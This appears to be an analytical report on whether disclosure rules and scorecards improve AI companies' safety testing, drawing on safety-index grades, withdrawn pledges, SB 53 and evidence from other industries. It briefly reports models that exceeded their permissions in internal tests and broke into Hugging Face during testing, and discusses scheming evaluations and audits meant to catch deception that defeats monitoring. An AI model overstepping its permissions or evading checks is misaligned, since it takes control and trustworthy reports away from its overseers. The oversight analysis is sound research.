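| Anthropic | B to C+ | C+ to B- | A- to B+ |
| OpenAI | B to C+ | C+ to C+ | B to B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ to C+ | C+ to C | C to B- |
| Meta | D to D+ | D+ to C- | D- to D+ |
| xAI | D to D- | D+ to D | C to D |
| Z.ai | D+ to F | D- to D- | C- to D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D to F | F to D- | D+ to D |
| DeepSeek | D to F | F to F | C- to D- |

Six of the eight companies got a lower grade for Risk Assessment, the domain that covers testing. Taken literally, this means testing got worse while the institute was publishing grades for it twice a year.

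Reviewers may have raised their standards as models became more capable, since tests that were adequate for a weaker model may not be adequate for a stronger one. OpenAI's grade fell from a B to a C+ even though the Future of Life Institute praised its broader set of evaluations and ranked it first in the domain. The panel had also changed slightly. The grades don't support the idea that disclosure has improved testing, and they are only weak evidence that testing declined.

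Google DeepMind's Information Sharing grade rose from a C to a B- while its Risk Assessment grade stayed the same. We would expect this if the company had improved its documents without changing its tests, but a difference between two letter grades can't establish that this happened.

Participation in the institute's survey hasn't grown either. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the participation of five leading companies in the Winter 2025 survey "a win for transparency". Five companies also took part in Summer 2026, but out of nine instead of eight. Meta joined and xAI dropped out, failing to respond for the first time since the first edition.

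xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh, probably in part because of its silence. Almost half the survey is about whistleblowing, which makes up most of the Governance domain, and xAI's grade there fell from a D to an F. This looks like readers treating silence as bad news. But a low grade is only a cost if someone acts on it, and xAI evidently didn't think a better one was worth answering 35 questions. Z.ai answered in both editions and still fell from a D+ to an F for Risk Assessment.

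### Pledges made in Seoul and to the White House

Governments have also asked companies to make public promises. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. Of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 Index, seven signed:

| Company | Signed the Seoul pledge | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Yes | Yes |
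| Mistral, Z.ai | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No | No |

Five of the seven signatories have therefore kept their promise to publish a framework, and neither of the two companies that didn't sign has one. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, based in Anthropic's case on the company's own survey answer. It lists the other three as still in progress.

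The pledge may well have led more companies to publish safety frameworks. Only four had published one when Alaga and colleagues proposed their grading rubric in 2024, and Stelling and colleagues later found twelve. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the pledge, and companies already planning a framework would have found the pledge easy to sign. Signatories had until the AI summit in France in February 2025 to publish, and two companies have missed that deadline by more than a year with no obvious penalty beyond bad grades.

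The White House obtained an earlier set of promises in July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing for severe risks, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024.

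The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with four. Every company described what its models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, covered all the risks named in the commitments. Eleven companies had published nothing that earned credit for protecting their models from theft, and the average on that commitment was 17%. (The figure of 22.9% elsewhere in the study can't be right, because the five remaining companies scored at most 66.7% each.)

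The 53% may be too low as a measure of conduct, because a company got no credit for anything it did in private. It may also be too high, because several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images when they didn't make any. The promises were also worded so vaguely that the two scorers at first agreed on only 76% of the scores.

Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree with Heikkilä's 2024 reporting for *MIT Technology Review*. She asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and labelling AI-made content, but less on public reporting and information sharing.

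Neither study shows whether the commitments changed what companies do, because nobody had scored the companies beforehand and a company can score well by committing to what it already does. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the group that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments were a better fit for its existing practices.

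The comparison is more encouraging for security against theft. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed how they protect their models, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of this to companies answering their questions. They are crediting their own project, and the two groups of companies differ, but a precise question from someone who will publish the answer seems to have produced more than a general promise that nobody monitored.

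### Promises that companies withdrew

The clearest evidence against the disclosure argument is that some companies have weakened or ignored their own published commitments. In 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, even though it had promised to share evaluation results.

xAI's decision to drop capability thresholds that Grok 4 had already exceeded is more damaging to the fourth premise. On the disclosure argument, a public limit should push a company to add safeguards once a model passes it. xAI removed the limits instead. Its reasons aren't public, so this may not have been an attempt to avoid embarrassment, but a precise public threshold does give a company that kind of temptation.

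Larger companies have retreated from promises to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. By that summer, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned such pledges, and one reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Axios took the findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

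Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these proposals depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. No company has offered to pause first, and the proposals do not specify what would start or end a pause.

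Publication made these retreats visible. Anyone could compare the old and new texts, and several people did. But the consequences seem to be too small to prevent such retreats. Anthropic kept first place in the Index, and its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- in the edition that followed its retreat. The new framework was more detailed and promised outside audits, so the reviewers may have been right to prefer it overall. But a company that looked only at the grade would conclude that it could drop its pause commitment and still score higher.

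One could reasonably argue that the companies never would have paused alone, and that admitting it is more honest. If so, the original pledges gave outsiders false comfort while they lasted.

### Changes since SB 53 took effect

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and report on their tests since January 2026, so they can no longer legally release a model without reporting its tests, as xAI did with Grok 4. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although some frameworks still lack measurable thresholds or independent audits.

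At least one company explicitly links its incident reporting to the law. Anthropic's February 2026 Frontier Compliance Framework explains how staff identify serious incidents and report them under Californian and European rules. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. California law still requires OpenAI to report critical incidents, so its answer doesn't mean it would keep one secret.

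More companies also appear to be reporting risk evaluations. Eight companies are in both the 2025 transparency index and the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. In the 2025 index, only two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published risk evaluations by the time they released their models. In the 2026 index, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also reported dangerous capability tests.

Most of that increase has little to do with SB 53:

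| Company | What changed | Why the law may not explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No credit in 2025, credit in 2026 | It had published test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but the transparency index counts only results published by release |
| xAI | No system card for Grok 4; tests reported for Grok 4.1 | It released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, after the governor signed the law but before it took effect |
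| Meta | No technical report for Llama 4; test results for Muse Spark | The timing fits, but Meta also adopted a new framework and had a more dangerous model to report on |

Meta is the most likely case of disclosure changing what a company does, but the observed change is in what Meta published. It may have run similar tests on Llama 4 without publishing the results.

A European rule may have done more to change a company's testing. The EU's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a risk that companies must assess. Wan and colleagues noticed that Google then added manipulation to its safety framework, and the company later reported manipulation tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may have been planning these tests anyway. If the Code did prompt them, the change came from a testing requirement rather than a disclosure requirement.

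SB 53 might also have made companies more cautious about what they promise, especially after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the timing of their policy changes isn't enough to tell. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after the law took effect, but it cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause alone. OpenAI had loosened its policy before the law existed.

### A decision without a published report

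In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what it had permission to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This is good evidence that internal tests can change a decision. OpenAI gave up a planned release of a commercially valuable product, which a company testing only for show would have been unlikely to do. OpenAI also acted more cautiously than its weakened public promises required.

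OpenAI acted before it had a system card for anyone to read, so the case isn't evidence that publishing the results changed its decision. Fear of later publicity could still have played a part. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and another such incident after a public release would have been much more embarrassing. But outsiders can't tell how much that fear mattered, because the company's managers might have made the same choice to avoid harming people or being sued, or because customers don't want a model that ignores its limits.

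The case also shows a limit to what the public can learn from system cards. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a model, so a company doesn't have to publish one for a model it never releases. If a company tested ten models and held back three, readers would see seven reports, all for released models, and might conclude that the tests never prevent a release. Companies could correct this by publishing a yearly count of the models they delayed, changed or withheld because of safety tests, without describing the models in detail.

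### What a causal study would need

Bommasani and colleagues warn that it is hard to say why a company changed its behaviour, because companies rarely explain themselves and usually have several reasons. But they describe one study of AI products that gives better evidence about the cause. In 2017, researchers audited face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they were much less accurate for some groups of people than for others. A year later, the gaps were considerably smaller in all three systems. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the 2017 audit hadn't covered, had gaps about as large as the first three had in 2017.

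The study is persuasive because it included two extra systems, Amazon's and Kairos's, which should have improved too if the whole industry had been improving anyway. The researchers also measured how well the systems worked instead of relying on the companies' descriptions.

In their 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues similarly compared companies they had scored before with companies new to the index. The previously scored companies did only about one point better. This might mean that an earlier score makes little difference, or that the index influenced both groups equally, since the new companies had been able to read the first edition and wrote reports for the same 100 indicators.

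A study of severe-risk testing would need to measure the tests themselves. Researchers could record how many attempts a company allows on each task, how much time its staff spend on elicitation, or how often outsiders who repeat a test get a higher score. They would need these figures from before disclosure began and from companies that didn't have to disclose.

Suppose that companies covered by a new reporting law raise their attempts per task from four to ten, while companies outside the law go from four to eight over the same period. Most of the covered companies' increase would probably have happened anyway. The estimated effect of the law is (10 − 4) − (8 − 4), or two attempts. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

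That assumption is doubtful for SB 53. Its main duties apply only to developers above a revenue limit, and smaller developers differ from larger ones in many other ways. A company just below the limit may also prepare for crossing it. Large developers have been preparing for the EU AI Act, so a researcher who compared them with small ones could easily mistake an effect of that act for an effect of SB 53.

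There are also too few companies to reliably detect a modest effect. Suppose the quality of testing were scored out of 100 at six companies covered by a disclosure law and six that were not. If unrelated factors gave the changes in their scores a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two groups' average changes would have a standard error of 20 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 11.5 points. That difference would have to be roughly 26 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a worthwhile improvement of ten points would probably go unnoticed.

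Researchers could partly get around this by comparing topics within companies. The people who run a scorecard could draw up 100 indicators, announce 50 chosen at random, and privately score all 100 before and after the announcement. If companies improved more on the announced half, the announcement would be the likely cause. With 13 companies, this would give 1,300 pairs of scores, though scores from the same company wouldn't be fully independent. If the scores were based on public documents, the experiment would show only whether grading changes disclosure. Researchers would need to see internal records to learn whether grading changes testing.

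Regulators are in the best position to obtain those records. The EU's AI Office already receives test results and accounts of elicitation that the public doesn't see, so it could track whether the tests improve. The same companies also have a duty to test adequately, so the office would still have to separate the effect of that duty from the effect of publication. It could do this by requiring fuller public summaries from some companies, chosen at random, a year before the others.

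## Evidence from mandatory reporting in other industries

Until a regulator runs such an experiment on AI companies, the best causal evidence on disclosure comes from older industries, especially four American cases: restaurant hygiene, heart surgery, toxic emissions and clinical trials. In each, researchers could compare what the public was told with another source, such as hospital records, air monitors or a public register.

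### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards. Inspectors started from 100 and deducted a fixed number of points for each type of violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants had to put the card in the window, except in cities that hadn't yet adopted the rule.

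Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied three years of inspections, restaurants' revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions across California. They estimated that compulsory grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

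The hospital figures matter because the inspectors seem to have become lenient. After the grade cards were introduced, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation to avoid giving a restaurant a B. If scores had risen only for that reason, the food would have been no safer. The fall in hospital admissions suggested that kitchens really were cleaner.

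*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) offered a different explanation for that fall. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history, apparently caused by contaminated eggs from one large ranch, had hit the south of the state in the years before the grades and was dying down just as the cards appeared. In Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had introduced the cards too, they found about the same "effect".

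They also found a fault in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, which dirty kitchens shouldn't affect. But their model assumed that the two kinds of illness followed the same trend everywhere except Los Angeles. The table shows how much this assumption matters when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California. The figures are changes in the logarithm of hospital admissions, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

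| | Separate trends | Shared trend |
|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness, Los Angeles | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| Foodborne illness, rest of Southern California | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive disorders, Los Angeles | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Other digestive disorders, rest of Southern California | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Apparent effect of the grades | +0.02 | −0.28 |

Allowing for rounding, the apparent effect is the gap between the two areas for foodborne illness minus the gap for other disorders. In the rest of Southern California, foodborne illness fell by 0.19 and other disorders rose by 0.09. The shared trend replaces both changes with their average, −0.05, so Los Angeles appears to have improved much more than its neighbours.

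Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply. They found that the decline was still pronounced compared with central and Northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have benefited nearby counties. That is possible, but the end of the outbreak seems the better explanation, because salmonella was already falling in Orange County before 1998 and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such spillovers.

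Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue, so there is still good evidence that the cards influenced customers and raised measured hygiene. It is unclear whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

### Death rates in heart surgery

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise the surgeons who took the hardest cases would have looked like the worst surgeons. But the states could adjust only for what was in their data, and a surgeon who has examined a patient often knows more.

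Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared changes in these two states with changes elsewhere, using records of older patients from 1987 to 1994. To study a group that surgeons couldn't select, they followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not the patient later had bypass surgery.

After the report cards came out, surgeons shifted bypass surgery towards healthier patients and performed more of it in total. Costs rose, and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

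An invented example shows how published death rates can improve while more people die. Suppose 1,000 patients could benefit from surgery. Of these, 800 are fairly healthy and have a 2% risk of dying with surgery. The other 200 are very ill, and their risk of dying is 10% with surgery and 20% without it.

| | Surgeons operate on everyone | Surgeons refuse the very ill |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among healthier patients | 16 | 16 |
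| Deaths among the very ill | 20 | 40 |
| Published death rate for surgery | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Total deaths | 36 | 56 |

Some earlier researchers had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care. They had looked only at patients who had the operation, so they could have missed the extra 20 deaths.

The report cards also did some good by shifting more of the sicker patients to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them, according to *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, NBER's summary of the study. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run. Their estimate depends on the assumption that New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the same trends as other states. It also doesn't cover later years, when hospitals might have improved their care.

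### Toxic emissions that companies report themselves

American law required certain facilities that made or used any of 581 toxic chemicals to report each year how much they released into the air, water or soil, according to *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory.

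Companies often calculate these releases instead of measuring them. In one method the National Academies describe, a company subtracts the amount of a chemical in its finished product from the amount it bought. A small error in either amount can cause a large error in the result. If a plant buys 1,000 tonnes and ships 990 in its products, it reports a release of 10 tonnes. A 1% error in the purchase figure could double the reported release or reduce it to zero.

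De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported air emissions with concentrations measured by EPA monitors. The plants reported large falls, but the monitors did not always show similar ones. Judging the law by the reported figures alone could therefore overstate its effect.

A mismatch between the reports and the monitor readings doesn't prove that a particular plant lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants that don't have to report, and wind affects their readings. The comparison is better evidence about how far to trust the reports than about whether the law reduced pollution.

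The EPA queries some of the reports. In early 2021, it described calling facilities that had reported the largest releases or the biggest changes since the previous year. Such calls could easily reveal a misplaced decimal point, but they are less likely to reveal a poor method that a plant uses every year, because the figures would look consistent.

### Clinical trial results

A 2007 American law requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors must also register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. The government clarified the rules in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

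DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results under the clarified rules by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of the trials, and for 40.9% on time. The on-time rate stopped improving in mid-2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

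Regulators could in theory have fined sponsors over $15 million a day for the 1,523 trials still missing results. DeVito and colleagues suggest that sponsors ignored the rule because regulators didn't appear to be enforcing it. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-industry sponsors. They were about twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest.

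These figures show how many sponsors obeyed the law, but not how many would have posted their results without it. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* has a before-and-after comparison for the trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 that were subject to them.

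The FDA's power over approvals may help explain this large improvement, because companies seeking approval need something from the agency and have to show it their evidence anyway. The comparison has no control group, so other changes over the same years could also have contributed.

Posting results doesn't guarantee that they are right. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, looked at large, late-stage trials published in leading journals. They found at least one discrepancy between the ClinicalTrials.gov and journal results in 74% of the trials. Some discrepancies may be trivial, but readers could discover them only because the sponsor had reported the trial twice.

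### Conditions for useful disclosure

Together, these cases suggest that disclosure is more likely to work when the measure is simple and standard, someone other than the reporting party takes or checks the measurement, readers can act on the result, and there is a penalty for not reporting.

| | Simple, standard measure | Outside measurement or checks | Readers who can act | Penalty for silence |
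|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | One score and a letter | County inspectors | Diners at the door | Display compulsory in most places |
| Heart surgery | Adjusted death rate | State analysts | Patients, doctors and insurers | Surgeons can't opt out of publication |
| Toxic emissions | Annual figure for each chemical | Few; EPA queries some reports | Neighbours, at some cost | Legal duty to report |
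| Clinical trials | Standard results tables | Website staff review submissions | Doctors and researchers | Large fines, apparently unused |
| AI evaluations | Differs between companies | Few | Regulators more than the public | Fines for missing reports |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but independent measurement may explain much of the improvement in Los Angeles. Inspectors visited restaurants and issued cards whether or not display was compulsory. Where display was voluntary, scores still rose by 3.25 points, almost as much as where it was compulsory. Jin and Leslie warn, however, that restaurants may also have been preparing for compulsory display.

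People are also more likely to use information if they see it when making a choice. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a study in which San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp. People's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12%, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%.

Report cards for heart surgery met all four conditions reasonably well, yet they harmed patients. Surgeons couldn't easily falsify a death, but they could influence which deaths were counted by choosing which patients to operate on. This suggests a fifth condition, that the reporting party should have little control over what the measure covers.

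### How AI evaluations compare

AI companies have far more control over their tests than surgeons had over their patients. The hypothetical company Alder, for example, got a low score without falsifying any answers, by asking each question once and marking refusals as wrong.

Dranove and colleagues dealt with selection by following every heart attack patient, including those who never had surgery. The closest equivalent for AI would be a register in which companies list each test before they run it. DeVito and colleagues could count missing trial results only because sponsors had already registered the trials. California's SB 53 doesn't require AI companies to register their tests in advance, so nobody can calculate what share of their results they publish.

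Even a register has gaps if the law exempts early work. Most phase 1 trials, in which researchers first try a drug on people, are exempt from the American reporting rule, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. SB 53 has a similar gap for models a company never releases.

Scores are also hard to compare, because companies allow different numbers of attempts. A shared test with fixed rules would help, but someone independent would need to mark it. If Los Angeles inspectors were willing to turn an 89 into a 90 for a restaurant they didn't own, a company's own staff may be even more tempted to turn a 60 into a 59 to avoid a delay. Jin and Leslie could see the spike at 90 because they had thousands of inspections, but an outsider with scores for only a dozen models probably couldn't detect such a pattern.

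Outside checks could catch this, though it matters who chooses and pays the checker, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Without outside checks, readers of AI companies' reports have no independent measurements to compare them with, much like readers of the Toxics Release Inventory who have no air monitors.

The public also has fewer ways to act on the information. A diner who sees a C grade can eat at another restaurant, but people can't protect themselves from an epidemic that an AI model helped cause by using a different chatbot. The European Commission has the closest equivalent to the diner's choice, because it can restrict a model or take it off the market.

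Large AI companies will probably publish on time more often than trial sponsors, who reported 41% of trials on time. California's attorney general has only a handful of large developers to follow, while the FDA has thousands of trials, and a missing system card is easy to notice. Large, experienced sponsors were also much better at reporting their trials. But the record on trial reporting shows that a large fine achieves little if companies don't expect anyone to impose it.

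### Changing tests and rare harms

The comparison is also weaker because AI companies keep changing their tests. Los Angeles changed its test too, in July 1997, by removing the inspectors' overall impression from the score. That change alone raised the average score by 8.1 points, nearly twice the effect of the grade cards. Jin and Leslie could separate the two effects because they had scores from the six months between that change and the introduction of the cards.

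AI companies often introduce a new test and a new model together, as OpenAI did with some of its most demanding biology tests for GPT-6 Astra. If the score changes, an outsider can't tell whether the new model or the new test caused the change. Companies could keep results comparable by running both the old and new tests on at least one model.

The other difference is that the most concerning harms are rare, which makes it hard to tell whether any policy works. Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. Hospital admissions varied so much that even a 20% reduction would have been hard to detect.

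Outbreaks make it harder to tell whether a fall in admissions is due to chance. Suppose a county expects 350 admissions a year. If people fell ill independently, chance would typically move the total by about 19 (√350), so a 20% fall, or 70 admissions, would stand out clearly. If they fell ill in outbreaks of 20, the total would typically vary by about 84 (20 × √17.5), and a fall of 70 could easily be luck.

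With AI, a single event might cause almost all the harm. Suppose a disclosure law cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would be 60% with the law (0.95¹⁰) and 35% without it (0.9¹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the law had worked, and waiting for stronger evidence would mean running the risk for longer.

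Researchers will have to rely on substitute measures, such as how often outside testers get a higher score from a model than the company did. But a substitute can improve while the danger grows, as the surgeons' published death rates did. The safest substitutes are probably those for which someone outside the company sets the questions, so that the company can't improve its results by choosing easier ones.

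## Independent checks on a company's results

An outsider can check a company's tests by setting the questions, inspecting the records of tests the company ran, recomputing its scores, looking for faults in its methods, or reviewing its decision to release the model. These checks support different claims and need different access, so the assurance that "independent testing" provides varies widely.

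### What each check can establish

| Check | Claim it supports | What the checker needs | What the checker could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting records | The company ran the tests | Dated logs, computing records, the exact model version | A bad test that the company ran as described |
| Rescoring transcripts | It reported the results accurately and completely | The model's raw answers, the scoring rules, a list of every test | Tests that the company left off the list |
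| Examining the methods and trying better ones | The tests could have found the danger | A version of the model that doesn't refuse, and time to test it | Abilities that no current method brings out |
| Reviewing the decision | The results justify the decision | Details of the safeguards, internal objections, staff interviews | Threats that nobody has thought of |

An exact rerun of a company's test mainly supports the first two claims, so it is a weaker check than it sounds. Alder, the invented company, got a score of 45 by asking each question once and marking refusals as wrong. An outsider who did the same would also get about 45, which would confirm that Alder had reported its result honestly but would repeat its mistake. The outsider would have to change the procedure to find out that the model could score 75.

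Outsiders also rarely have time to rerun every test. Suppose a company ran 40 tests and an auditor repeats ten of them, chosen at random. If the company misreported ten of the 40, the auditor has a 96% chance of repeating at least one of those. If it misreported only one, the chance is 25%. A random sample will usually expose widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single concealed result. The auditor could improve the odds by always repeating the tests that mattered most to the release decision.

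### What access an evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes between an evaluator's access to the model, the information the company provides about it, and the time allowed for testing. An evaluator can, for example, have extensive access to the model but almost no time to test it.

Evaluators with *black-box* access can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. *Grey-box* access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible answer. *White-box* access lets them examine everything inside the model and retrain it.

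Access to log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, and has a 30% chance of choosing the right option. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 100 runs to estimate that chance to within nine percentage points, while one who sees the log-probabilities can read it off after a single run.

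Black-box access can reveal a lot if the company turns off its filters and supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Reading the model's reasoning also helps evaluators tell whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it didn't try. But a black-box tester who knows nothing about the company's own tests can only produce a new score. To check the company's score, the tester needs to know the company's results and methods, including whether it tested a specially trained version of the model.

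Companies often give evaluators little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can fix faults in their tests, which helps them avoid both false alarms and missed dangers. They also need continued access to the same version of the model, because otherwise nobody can repeat their work after the company updates the model.

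*Expanding External Access* proposes three levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with much greater capabilities than earlier ones |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

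The levels are meant to clarify the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an evaluator with excellent access to one model may learn little about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

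| Level | Time and access | Independence | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Usually a few weeks; black-box access; a few internal documents | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; anything the company hides |
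| AAL-2: moderate | Months; grey-box access; test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Accredited auditors with several sources of income and limits on moving to or from AI companies | The auditor reproduced the company's evaluations, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years; white-box access; authority to examine anything | Someone other than the company pays; an oversight body can inspect the audit | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
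| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

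Auditors can catch weak testing more easily than a result the company hides. An auditor at AAL-1 could probably catch Alder's poor elicitation, because a few weeks with a version of the model that doesn't refuse would be enough to ask each question several times and find the higher score. But if Alder had tested well and left an alarming result out of its system card, the same auditor might never learn of it. An AAL-2 auditor, with test logs and staff interviews, would have a better chance of finding it.

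The AAL-2 example also shows how an auditor can stop short of the fourth claim. A company can follow its release procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model if the procedure is too lenient. AAL-2 auditors would also check most or all of the company's safety case, its structured argument that the model is safe enough. That comes closer to judging the release decision, but the auditor still needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable.

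### Outside testing in practice

The Future of Life Institute found in its Summer 2026 Index that almost no company gets an independent review of its safety evaluations. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit", and Google DeepMind received a similar criticism. Some companies do let outsiders run their own tests before release, but the terms vary widely.

Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute early versions of Claude Opus 4.7. The institute tested the model's hacking ability and looked for signs that it was pursuing goals of its own, with its reasoning switched on and off. The institute could read that reasoning in full. The grading sheet lists no outside tests for biological weapons, so this work couldn't confirm Anthropic's conclusions about them. The institute may publish its findings only after Anthropic has reviewed and possibly redacted them, and Anthropic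 wrote its own summary for the system card.

OpenAI used more testers for GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology, the security firm Irregular tested its hacking ability, and Apollo looked for scheming. British and American government institutes also took part. At the highest level of access, testers could use a version trained not to refuse, with no filters. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks, or at most 15 working days. The EU's Code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most risks.

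Apollo "did not find evidence" that the version it tested posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the models it used for comparison. This helps show whether the new model was worse, but it doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, because the older models might already have been too risky.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Its list of testers with no financial ties to the company included the two government institutes and METR, but not Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio. Google DeepMind also pays testers for their time and says it checks their independence. The Future of Life Institute still regards payment by developers as a limit on independence.

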